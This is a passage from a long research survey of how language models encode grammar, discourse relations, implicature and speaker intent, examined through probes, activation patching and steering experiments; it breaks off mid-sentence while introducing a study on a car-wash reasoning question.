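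### Grammar and meaning across the layers

Early research on BERT suggested that transformers process grammar first and meaning later. The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports a wide consensus that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, with syntax trees easiest to recover from layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer version. It also cites evidence that basic syntactic information appears earlier than high-level semantic features, although semantics is spread across the whole model. Newer evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), which analyzes the geometry of hidden states instead of training a probe, finds signs of syntax in early layers and only hints of semantics in late ones. Graichen and colleagues found that studies most often report the best probing results in the middle layers, but that they vary in which layers they count as "middle".

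*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The study used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". It also paired sentences with paraphrases. It then measured whether the two sentences in each pair had similar neighbours among the other sentences, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Sentences with matching grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer, while paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones. So the model encodes grammar strongly throughout, and meaning most strongly in the central layers.

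The researchers then tried to separate the two. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same grammatical pattern mostly cancels out their meanings and leaves the pattern. Averaging translations of one sentence into six languages leaves the meaning. They removed each average's direction from the sentence vectors and tested what remained, reporting the best layer each time:

| Direction removed | Correct grammatical pattern | Correct paraphrase among top three |
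|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |

The separation is striking, but "grammar" here means only the sequence of parts of speech, and many words have the same part of speech in nearly every sentence. That may explain why the signal is strong in the first layers, before the model has used much of the context. The sentences also had at most ten words, and a relative clause like the one about the chef is a harder test.

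### Whether models use the grammar that probes find

None of this shows that a model relies on the grammar that can be recovered with a probe. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained syntactic probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compared the probes' accuracy with how well the models preferred grammatical sentences, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself". Overall, models whose syntax trees were easier to recover were not significantly better at choosing the grammatical sentence. For some difficult pairs, the study checked only the link that should determine which sentence is grammatical, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60% of the time.

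Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap within single models. The person who is to leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase 95.8% of the time for the first type of sentence but only 58.3% for the second, where the nearest noun is the wrong answer. Yet a probe recovered the right person from the model's hidden states every time. The benchmark has only 48 items across three languages, and the probe's score is the best over many layers and combinations of tokens, which inflates it. The gap is so large that these limitations probably don't explain all of it.

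Better evidence of use comes from interventions, which Graichen and colleagues found in only 19% of the studies they reviewed. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested a specific theory of how a vector could record who did what to whom. The theory gives each word a "filler" vector f and each grammatical position a "role" vector r. It combines every pair into a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, and adds up the grids:

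h ≈ W · vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here vec lists the grid's entries as one long vector, and W and b are learned. In a small example, the word vectors are (2, 1) for "linguist" and (0, 3) for "student", and the role vectors are (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. If we leave out the verb, "The linguist will see the student" gives a grid whose first column is (2, 1) and whose second is (0, 3). "The student will see the linguist" swaps the columns. Adding the word vectors without their roles would give (2, 4) for both sentences. Multiplying the grid by the subject vector returns the first column, which is the word vector of the sentence's subject.

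Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for over 90% of the variance in the vectors from three text-embedding models, and over 60% of the variance in the hidden state at the full stop in three generative models. So text embeddings can keep grammatical roles, at least in short sentences with a fixed form, even if they lose some implied meaning.

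To test causation, they gave the generative models an active sentence followed by an unfinished passive one: "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The right continuation is "linguist". They replaced "linguist" with "actor" in a second prompt and patched hidden states between the two runs. They then repeated the experiment with vectors calculated from the formula by exchanging "linguist" and "actor" in the subject role. Across layers and positions, the calculated patches had almost exactly the same effects as the real ones, with correlations above 0.999 in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

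This is strong evidence that the formula captures something the models use, but weaker evidence that they use it as a subject role. The missing word is always the only person the passive sentence hasn't mentioned, so a model could get it right without tracking grammar. The researchers also chose the roles themselves and used one sentence template with 77 occupations and five verbs.

### The "so" and "but" task

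*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) extended patching to relations between clauses and sentences. In one example, the prompt gives two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and the model has to complete either "Bob is hungry, so" or "Bob is hungry, but". The first ending is correct after "so", and the second is correct after "but". Because only the connective differs between the prompts, it must cause any change in the answer.

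The researchers built 27,754 such instances from four collections of text. The largest share, 11,843, came from the Penn Discourse Treebank and covered 13 relations, with up to five alternative connectives for each original. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings. One of the researchers checked 40 instances and judged them all valid.

The main model was GPT-2 medium, released in 2019. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. After training only to follow the task's format, the model chose correctly 46% of the time with the original connectives and 58% with the alternatives. Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on separate examples of the task itself, which raised both figures to 80%.

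### Finding the connections that matter

Instead of whole hidden states, Miao and Kan patched individual connections, each of which carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or feed-forward network, to a later one. They ran the model on the "but" prompt and restored one connection to its value from the "so" prompt. Let L be the model's score for "he goes to the canteen" minus its score for "the canteen is closed". The effect of restoring connection e is

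g(e) = L("but" run with e restored) − L("but" run)

Testing every connection separately would take far too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from component u to component v,

g(e) ≈ (z_u in "so" run − z_u in "but" run) · ∇ᵥL

where z_u is the output of u and ∇ᵥL, the gradient, measures how quickly L changes as the input to v changes in the "but" run. If the output of u is (2, 1) in the "so" run and (1, 1) in the "but" run, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.5), the estimated effect is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.3. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, and it made their search about a thousand times faster. It treats the network as if it responded in a straight line, so it can misjudge connections whose effect changes sharply.

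Miao and Kan averaged these estimates over 32 instances of each relation and ranked the connections by size, whether positive or negative. The top ones form what they call a discursive circuit. To test a circuit, they restored all its connections together and measured

faithfulness = L after restoring the circuit / L of the full model on the "so" prompt

A faithfulness score of 100% means that the circuit restores the model's full preference for the original ending. With nothing restored, the score is negative because the model prefers the other ending. On average, the fine-tuned model favoured the right answer by about 7.1 points with original connectives and 6.6 with alternatives, so the score starts at around −93%.

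Restoring about 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, brought it to around 90%, while restoring random sets of that size had almost no effect. A more demanding comparison used a circuit for a different task, in which a model reads that John and Mary visited a bar and must identify John as the person Mary handed a beer to. That circuit levelled off near 50%, so about half of the effect may come from general machinery for picking an answer out of the context, though this is a rough reading of an average over relations. For two of the 13 relations, the "and" type and the "in other words" type, the John-and-Mary circuit did at least as well as the discursive circuits, so there is little sign of specialized machinery for them.

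The circuits for any two relations also shared about 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Miao and Kan compared these discursive circuits with circuits for word-level features such as negation and synonymy. In lower layers, the discursive circuits consisted of connections that the word-level features also used. Connections unique to discourse appeared higher up, mostly starting in layers 8 to 16 of 24.

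### Transfer to other theories of discourse

Linguists disagree about which discourse relations exist. Miao and Kan took the circuits from the Penn Discourse Treebank and tested them on a newer collection with the same labels, then on collections that follow two other theories, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) and Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT). With about 200 connections, the Treebank circuits nearly matched circuits found on each new collection. They did worst on the SDRT collection, reaching only 50% faithfulness with 100 connections. That collection consists of chat messages between players of the board game Catan, and some of the failures involved exclamations such as "yay!!!!!" or sentences with no subject, which are rare in the Treebank.

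This is good evidence that the circuits work on different kinds of text. It is weaker evidence that the model has a representation that all the theories share, because Miao and Kan first translated each theory's labels into Treebank relations. SDRT's "Explanation", for example, became "Reason" and appeared in the prompt as "because", so the prompts used the same connectives for every collection.

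### Larger models and unmarked relations

When Miao and Kan repeated the main experiment on GPT-2 large, they found similar circuits that needed fewer connections. GPT-2 large and the model in the main experiment are both tiny by current standards. The method uses so much memory that Miao and Kan processed one example at a time, and they expect larger models to require more efficient techniques. Zhang and McCoy tested models with up to 20 billion parameters, but they patched whole hidden states and studied relations within a sentence.

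The fine-tuning is a bigger concern, because GPT-2 medium performed close to chance before it. Some of the circuit may be something the model learned for this task rather than part of how it ordinarily processes text. The endings may also have made the task too easy. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to make the relations as obvious as possible and suggested negation or contrast for endings that follow words like "but". A model could learn to pair "but" with negative-sounding endings and make little use of the information about Bob. As a check, Miao and Kan wrote 65 endings by hand and saw similar trends, although a human writer may well produce the same cues.

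Every prompt also contains a connective that marks the relation. Without it, "Bob is hungry. He goes to the canteen" and "Bob is hungry. The canteen is closed" are both acceptable, so the task has no single right answer. Readers of the second version still infer that Bob has a problem, much as they infer that Jin is upset because Kim left. To test whether a model makes this kind of inference, an experiment would have to keep both sentences fixed and ask about something that depends on the unstated relation, such as whether Bob is likely to get lunch.

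## What hidden states encode about a speaker's purpose and implied meaning

The grammar of "Who leaves fingerprints these days?" marks it as a question but doesn't show whether the speaker wants an answer. A detective might be asking for names, while a burglar might be mocking the idea that anybody still gets caught that way. A probe that separates such cases has to use information about the speaker's purpose, or at least a cue that tends to accompany it.

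### Rhetorical questions on Twitter and Reddit

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, looked for the distinction between rhetorical and informational questions in the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used two human-labeled datasets. The Twitter set has 4,997 questions, 2,332 of them rhetorical, and includes the tweet that came before each question. The Reddit set has 971 questions, 609 of them rhetorical, and includes the paragraph in which each question appeared.

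For each passage, they took either the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens, and kept only the 64 directions in which these vectors varied most. They then fitted three linear probes to separate rhetorical from informational passages. The first was the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. The second was logistic regression, which adjusts its weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The third was a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

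They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen rhetorical question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen informational one:

AUROC = P(score of a rhetorical question > score of an informational question)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off between the labels.

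With last-token states, the two trained probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. The difference of means started at 0.60 to 0.65 in the early layers and rose to about 0.8 in the deeper ones. Averaging over all tokens never beat using the last token with the trained probes, and its results on Reddit varied erratically from layer to layer. This is probably because the average includes many tokens from before the question.

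Yao and colleagues report neither a baseline that uses only the words of the passage nor a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed. Bag-of-tokens models do well on many pragmatic datasets, so some of the 0.9 score may come from phrases like "who cares" that are usually rhetorical.

### How two accurate probes can track different things

A probe trained on one collection reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. The probes could transfer this well without both having found a single "rhetorical" direction in the models. In an invented example, one probe gives high scores to questions that set up an argument, and the other to short, exclamatory wording.

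| Question | Type | Argument probe | Wording probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why would he leave prints? He wore gloves, and he knew the house..." | Rhetorical | 6 | 2 |
| "Who needs a key? The window was open, and the dog was asleep..." | Rhetorical | 5 | 4 |
| "You call that a lock?" | Rhetorical | 4 | 5 |
| "Seriously?" | Rhetorical | 2 | 6 |
| "Which window was it? I checked the front, but not the back..." | Informational | 3 | 1 |
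| "Wait, when was this?" | Informational | 1 | 3 |

Each probe correctly orders seven of the eight possible pairs of a rhetorical and an informational question, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. However, the two questions that score highest on one probe are both different from the two that score highest on the other.

Yao and colleagues found something similar in the real data. They ranked the same questions with two probes, one trained on that collection and one trained on the other, then compared the top fifth of each ranking. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists, was often below 0.2. The lists therefore often shared less than a third of their questions.

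The Reddit test set has 484 questions, so each probe's top fifth contains about 97, and an index of 0.2 means that two top fifths have about 32 questions in common. If 63% of the test questions are rhetorical, as in the full set, two probes that perfectly separated rhetorical questions from the rest but ranked the rhetorical ones in unrelated ways would share about 31. So the probes seem to draw roughly the same boundary between rhetorical and other questions, but to rank the rhetorical questions in largely unrelated ways.

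The lists of lowest-scoring questions overlapped more, with an index of about 0.3 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues infer that informational questions are more alike than rhetorical ones. On Reddit, the difference could be due to the smaller number of informational questions, since the same calculation for the bottom fifth gives 0.37. But the lowest-scoring lists also overlapped more when Yao and colleagues compared different probes trained on the same collection, even on Twitter, where slightly fewer than half of the questions are rhetorical. Their inference may therefore be partly right.

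In Qwen3-32B, the two difference-of-means directions gave their highest scores to different kinds of Reddit passages. Those that scored highest with the Reddit direction tended to be long arguments held together by questions. In the top passage, "Who but us cares?" opens a case against human self-importance. Those that scored highest with the Twitter direction tended to use questions briefly and locally, such as for a joke at the end of some legal advice. The second-highest passage for that direction was a set of real requests for information that sounded incredulous. These are only a handful of passages, but they are what one would expect if "rhetorical" covers several habits of speech that are each encoded differently in the hidden states.

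Yao and colleagues tested causation by giving Qwen3-32B 400 Twitter contexts and adding the difference-of-means vector while the model wrote a follow-up question. GPT-5.1 rated the results from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). Stronger steering raised the ratings, which reached about 7 at several layers. The vector can evidently make the model write more rhetorically, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same direction to interpret other people's questions. They also didn't compare the vector with a random one of the same length.

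### Early tests with cosines and surprisal

Before researchers probed current models for pragmatic meaning, several tested small models by comparing vectors and probabilities. In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) studied the inference from "some" to "not all", called a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. They compared the vectors of 198 "some" sentences with those of matching "not all" and "possibly all" versions. For example, they compared "Some information should be secret" with "Not all information should be secret" and "Possibly all information should be secret". The "not all" version was closer for 170 sentences in BERT and 145 in GPT-2.

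That result is weak evidence of an implicature. "Possibly all information" is an odd way to begin a sentence, and its vector may be further away for that reason alone.

Their other experiment used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is:

surprisal(S) = −log₂ P(S | context)

Cho and Kim put each "some" sentence after a question with "all" ("Should all information be secret?") or with "any". Only the "all" question makes the implied meaning "not all" relevant, and people take longer over "some" after that question. Less probable continuations have higher surprisal, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. GPT-2's median surprisal was 6.33 bits after "all" and 6.09 after "any", while BERT's barely changed.

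Cho and Kim conclude that GPT-2 is sensitive to context and that BERT has "not all" built into its representation of "some". The numbers don't support conclusions this strong. BERT's median surprisal was about 0.0004 bits, a probability of over 99.9% in both cases, which left almost no room for a difference. GPT-2's difference of 0.24 bits means one probability was about 1.2 times the other. Also, as Cho and Kim describe the method, these probabilities are for the token after the answer, not the answer itself.

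*Manner implicatures in large language models* (Cong, 2024) tested whether models capture what speakers imply by choosing a roundabout expression. "The intruders caused the victims to die" suggests that the intruders killed them indirectly, because the speaker could have said "killed". In one test, a model passed only if it gave the indirect reading lower surprisal after "caused to die" and the direct reading lower surprisal after "killed". A model that guessed would pass 25% of the time. Most of the seven models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost never passed, because they preferred the same reading whichever sentence came first.

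A fixed preference like this may reflect only the wording of the readings. If "directly" is a more common ending than "indirectly", it will have the lower surprisal after either sentence. A more sensitive test would check whether changing "killed" to "caused to die" shifts the difference between the two surprisals.

Cong also compared sentence vectors, expecting equivalent sentences to be closest, then those where one entails the other, then those where one only implies the other. No model produced this order for "I'm aware of it", "I'm not unaware of it" and "I'm slightly aware of it". GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, did about as well as the transformers. Cong acknowledges that cosine similarity is poorly suited to this test, because it is the same in both directions and entailment isn't. Prompting did no better. Given definitions of the possible relations, Gemini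 1.5 Flash classified these pairs correctly 28% of the time.

These methods can also disagree about a single model. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2 models on 60 scales, such as "good" and "excellent", using both sentence probabilities and prompted answers. The correlations between the two were mostly about 0.10 to 0.25. The Qwen2 models were nearly perfect at choosing between two numbered readings, but the implied reading was always number 1, so a model that always answered "1" would have scored just as well.

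### "Some" in current models

The problem with testing newer models on "some" and "all" is different: the test items are too familiar. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B identified the implied belief in every "some" item even when the researchers withheld the speaker's words. On naturally occurring implicatures, people scored 78%, the best model scored 60%, and all the other models did worse than random guessing.

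Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, avoided some of this difficulty by comparing each model with itself. They studied reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, and varied only the length of that chain. After reading "Some boys play", the model was asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes not all boys play. Both answers are defensible, so the score measures the model's interpretation rather than its accuracy.

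In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the "not all" reading of "some", or the "not both" reading of "or", less common. In GPT-5, these readings were 20.6 and 18.8 points less common, respectively, at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the opposite effect for "some", and the direction of the effect in Claude models depended on the answer format.

Kou and colleagues also cut off each chain of thought partway and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% after the full chain of thought. It seems to accept the everyday reading at first and switch to the strictly logical one as it reasons further.

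This fits poorly with relevance theorists' view that inferring an implicature takes effort, since more thinking should then produce more implicatures. It fits better with the rival view that hearers get "not all" by default and cancel it when they check the literal meaning. The pattern was different for implicatures that depend on the situation, such as the one in the gloves exchange. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers to questions rose by 17.5 points.

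Kou and colleagues cut text and did not examine hidden states. Their results still matter for probing for "not all", because a single model can favour opposite readings of the same sentence a few hundred tokens apart. A probe at the end of the prompt might correctly detect a reading that the model later stops favouring.

### Politeness, presupposition and speech acts

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, probed TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model, for four kinds of social meaning, with only 56 items for each. Japanese speakers choose verb forms according to their relationship with the listener and the person they are talking about. Each item has two versions of a scenario that differ in, for example, the relationship between the speakers. Braun trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to tell the versions apart, then checked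 how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario.

| What the items test | Probe accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Preferred continuation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Honorific verb forms | 96% | 93% |
| Who an unstated subject is | 48% | 77% |
| Verbs that mark in-group and out-group | 38% | 79% |
| Indirect refusals | 95% | 43% |

The honorific result is the most convincing because both measures agree. But the prompt states the relationship outright, so the probe may be detecting that relationship rather than the politeness it calls for.

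For indirect refusals, the probe was nearly perfect but the model's choices usually stayed the same. Braun attributes this to a flaw in the items, which confound politeness with the length of the continuation. The two middle rows show the reverse, and Braun suggests that the model computes the answer while generating the continuation. That is possible, but a linear probe at one position can easily miss information that is present. The 38% accuracy is also suspiciously far below chance, which can happen when one version of an item is in the training data and a nearly identical version with the opposite label is in the test data.

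Recent work on presupposition, speech acts and irony has mostly tested models' answers rather than what their hidden states contain. Kou and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on presuppositions by 22.2 points. The recent work on sarcasm that Yao and colleagues cite consists of a benchmark and a prompting method.

Some of these tests would adapt well to probing. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) rewrites conditional sentences in ways that can preserve or block a presupposition. "Theo's wife hates sonnets" presupposes that Theo has a wife, but "Either Theo has no wife or his wife hates sonnets" does not. A probe that had only learned to react to "his wife" would wrongly detect the presupposition in the second sentence.

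*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) puts the same utterance in two conversations, as a direct speech act in one and an indirect one in the other. Most of the models tested did significantly worse on the indirect version, with Claude 3 Opus the exception. Because the utterance is the same in both, its wording can't reveal which kind of act it is. The preceding conversation still might, so a probe would also need to be tested on conversations unlike those in its training data. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which probes for a sender's intent, takes a similar precaution by holding out one phrasing at a time.

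### Surrounding words and the shared situation

Some philosophers would deny that an experiment of this kind could find pragmatic meaning in a language model. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes co-text, the words around an expression, from context, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose, and the world the speaker and hearer share. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. Durt argues that a language model has only co-text, and that adding cameras or motors wouldn't change this because their signals would reach the model as more data to relate to other data.

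Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, describe in more detail what people rely on in conversation. Speakers track their common ground, the information they all take for granted, and update it with every remark. "We should go there" makes no sense until the common ground includes a place that "there" could refer to. Hearers also need to judge what the speaker intends and whether the speaker is cooperating. Whether a speech act succeeds can depend on facts outside the words. Someone without the authority to marry a couple can't do it just by saying the right sentence, and a bet requires the other side to accept.

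The objection is correct that a model's hidden states for a text depend only on its weights and that text. If a sincere reviewer and a sarcastic one type the same sentence with nothing else around it, the model computes identical hidden states for both, so no probe could distinguish the two cases.

The usual reply is that people's purposes and situations affect what they write, so text carries traces of them. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Reto Gubelmann, who holds that the meaning of utterances depends on a community's practices, and that the norms of those practices leave traces in training data. Suppose that most people who write "I wore gloves" after a question about fingerprints go on as if they had left none. A model will predict the rest of the conversation better if its hidden state at "gloves" encodes this implied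 denial. It can learn the pattern from what people write after such answers, without any experience of gloves or burglars.

Durt accepts much of this. He thinks patterns of word use are so closely tied to human life that processing them can make up for a lot of missing context, though he denies that this amounts to understanding. The reply is strongest when a person reading a transcript could also work out what the speaker meant. If the transcript leaves the meaning unclear, the human reader has to guess too.

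A probe can help answer the factual part of this dispute, which is how much of a speaker's implied meaning can be recovered from co-text. The best test would keep the answer fixed, vary the situation described before it, and check the probe on situations and phrasings unlike those in its training data. It would also need a baseline given only the words. If the probe succeeded across a wide range of situations, it would be hard to argue that hidden states encode only topic and wording. If it failed, the objection would gain some support, though a probe's failure is never conclusive.

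Probe results like these would not show that a model understands the speaker, because Durt and his opponents could agree on every probe score and still disagree about what understanding requires. They also would not reveal what the speaker privately intended. The labels in such datasets normally come from annotators who read the text, so even a perfect probe would only match the annotators' judgments. If a Reddit user sincerely wanted an answer to "Who but us cares?" but every annotator took the question as rhetorical, a probe that classified it as rhetorical would be scored as correct.

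## When a model encodes what was meant but does not act on it

Someone who tells a chatbot about the first birdhouse they built may want congratulations but get a list of improvements. The model may not have worked out what the person wanted, or it may have done so but with too little effect on the reply. A probe can show only that a model encodes the intent, not that it uses the intent when writing, so researchers in two 2026 projects combined probes with interventions and records of the models' answers.

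### Messages with identical endings

Alex Kwon wrote 120 messages for *They Infer What You Meant*, about 60 things a sender had made. One begins "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one", and its partner begins "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish". Both end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The first sender wants acknowledgment and the second wants criticism.

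Kwon trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of message using the hidden state just before the model starts its reply. A probe could still pick up the wording of the openings, so Kwon wrote eight openings for each intent, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A bag-of-words classifier scored 46 to 48% on this test, about chance. The probe reached 100% in all six models, which came from four families and had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

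In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24 of 36. When Kwon deliberately used wording that gave the intent away, accuracy was already 100% at layer 6, so the slower rise suggests that the middle layers compute something that isn't obvious from the words. The probe also scored 99% on two models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. That fits the argument that people's writing contains evidence of their purposes.

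The bag-of-words baseline is weak partly because it treats "proud" and "pleased" as unrelated, so it will almost certainly fail on a new opening. Even a model's token embeddings hold some information about which words are similar, so a probe could beat this baseline just by detecting talk of pride or of flaws in general. Averaged token embeddings would be a harder baseline to beat.

In a second set of messages, the sender never states the wish. A birthday present for the sender's mother implies a wish for appreciation, and a piece for a portfolio implies a wish for scrutiny. Probes identified the implied wish 87 to 95% of the time in the six models, against 65% for the bag of words. A present for one's mother is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages of both kinds and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B,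 where chance is 50%. Llama's high score on the implied wishes therefore probably depends a good deal on the particular situations.

### What the models replied

Kwon then checked how often each model avoided offering feedback when the sender wanted acknowledgment. Kwon used a list of typical phrases to identify the offers, and the resulting labels matched the majority of three human raters on 88% of 60 sampled replies. The last column gives the results with steering.

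| Model | No unwanted feedback, by default | No unwanted feedback, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models offered unwanted feedback in 35 to 43% of their replies, although the probe could identify the intent every time. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest models and did best.

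The sender's intent did affect these three models' replies, though not reliably. When the sender asked for criticism, the two smaller Qwen models offered feedback 77% and 80% of the time, and Llama did so 68% of the time, all much higher rates than when the sender wanted acknowledgment. The failure was often mild. The messages name an object without including it, and one typical reply said the model would love to read the story and give feedback if the sender cared to share it.

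### Steering compared with instructions

Kwon steered with the probe's weight vector instead of the difference of means, which had not worked at the layer where the probe performed best. Adding the vector at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. At one and a half times full strength, the text became incoherent. In two models, Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and tested them on the other half, where the replies still improved.

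Clear instructions had a similar effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit statement of what the sender wanted raised the share to 93%, and combining it with steering gave 100%. Steering alone gave 98%, but that is only three more messages out of 60 than the explicit statement, so it wasn't clearly better. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model treated the hint as permission to help. This was one hint tested on one small model, and the two margins of error overlap slightly.

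Almost any large disturbance might change how a model replies, so Kwon also tried 48 random vectors of the same length. Reversing the learned vector, so that it pushed towards criticism instead of acknowledgment, changed the number of replies with feedback only slightly more than the most effective random vector did. The changes were 14 and 13 out of 24 in Qwen2.5-3B, and 16 and 15 in Qwen2.5-7B.

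Steering failed this test on another implied intent, whether a sender who describes a difficulty wants support or practical help. Probes identified the intent in 71 to 86% of cases, compared with 57% for the bag of words. Reversing the learned vector changed 6 replies in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini, while random vectors changed up to 19 and 16, respectively. The probe results are evidence that the models encode this intent, but the steering results give no evidence that the learned direction affects their replies more than a random one does.

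Even where steering worked, it didn't make the models better at responding to what each sender wanted. When Kwon added the acknowledgment vector to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. In the Qwen models, the vector suppressed almost all feedback, whether or not the sender wanted it. It seems to make a model treat nearly everyone as wanting acknowledgment. Kwon argues that the vector isn't simply a switch for feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is weak evidence, since most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

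The effect also wore off in Qwen2.5-3B as replies got longer. At 45 tokens, 3 of 24 steered replies offered feedback, but at 100 tokens, 17 did. Nearly all the messages came from templates. The probe classified all 23 freely written messages correctly, and steering also worked on them, but Kwon wrote those too.

### Why the best layer to read is not the best layer to steer

Kwon repeated the steering at several depths and compared its effect with the probe's accuracy at the same layer.

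| Model | Layer | Probe accuracy | No unwanted feedback after steering there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (65% unsteered) | 11 | 76% | 60% |
| | 24 | 100% | 67% |
| | 28 | 99% | 100% |
| | 33 | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (57% unsteered) | 10 | 99% | 77% |
| | 14 | 100% | 83% |
| | 27 | 100% | 87% |

The gap is clear in Qwen2.5-3B. The probe is perfect at layer 24, where steering does almost nothing, but steering works every time four layers later. Kwon interprets this as the model encoding the intent first and only later passing it to the part of the computation that composes the reply. The case for a gap in Llama is weaker, because steering at layer 10 already raised the share from 57% to 77%. Kwon doesn't count this as an effect because the margins of error overlap, but a difference can be real even when the margins overlap, especially when both figures come from the same 60 messages.

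Gaps like this can arise because a probe needs only a consistent difference between the two kinds of message in a layer's activations, while steering also needs the later layers to respond when those activations are shifted in that direction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a layer's value for steering depends on both how readable the information is and how much the remaining layers can still change the output.

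Wang and colleagues tested this with emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sounds or images identified emotions in text best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a "joy" vector at that layer raised the rated probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at four earlier layers raised the probability by 0.55. They describe this as a 26-fold difference, but it compares four layers with one. Adding the vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

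Steering at too early a layer can also fail. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a layer where probes worked well, but the effect vanished within a few layers. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers undo a disturbance.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering works best before the layer where probes do best, while in Qwen2.5-3B it works only after the layer where the probe peaks. Some such mismatch may be normal for many kinds of information, including information that a model uses without trouble. Kwon acknowledges not having run the same comparison on an intent that models reliably act on. Without that comparison, the gap between layers is poor evidence that a model is failing to use what it encodes.

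### The car-wash question

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) describes a Mastodon user who wanted to wash their car and, in February 2026, asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The user didn't need to state this constraint because any listener can work it out from the purpose of the trip. It isn't strictly an implicature, since the speaker may not mean to convey it, but a model needs to make a similar inference to answer well.

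A model that always answered "drive" would pass this test without making the inference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore pair such questions with versions in which the constraint no longer applies. Somebody who only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash can walk. In a companion study from August 2026, the researchers gave 14 models four versions of each of 100 scenarios:

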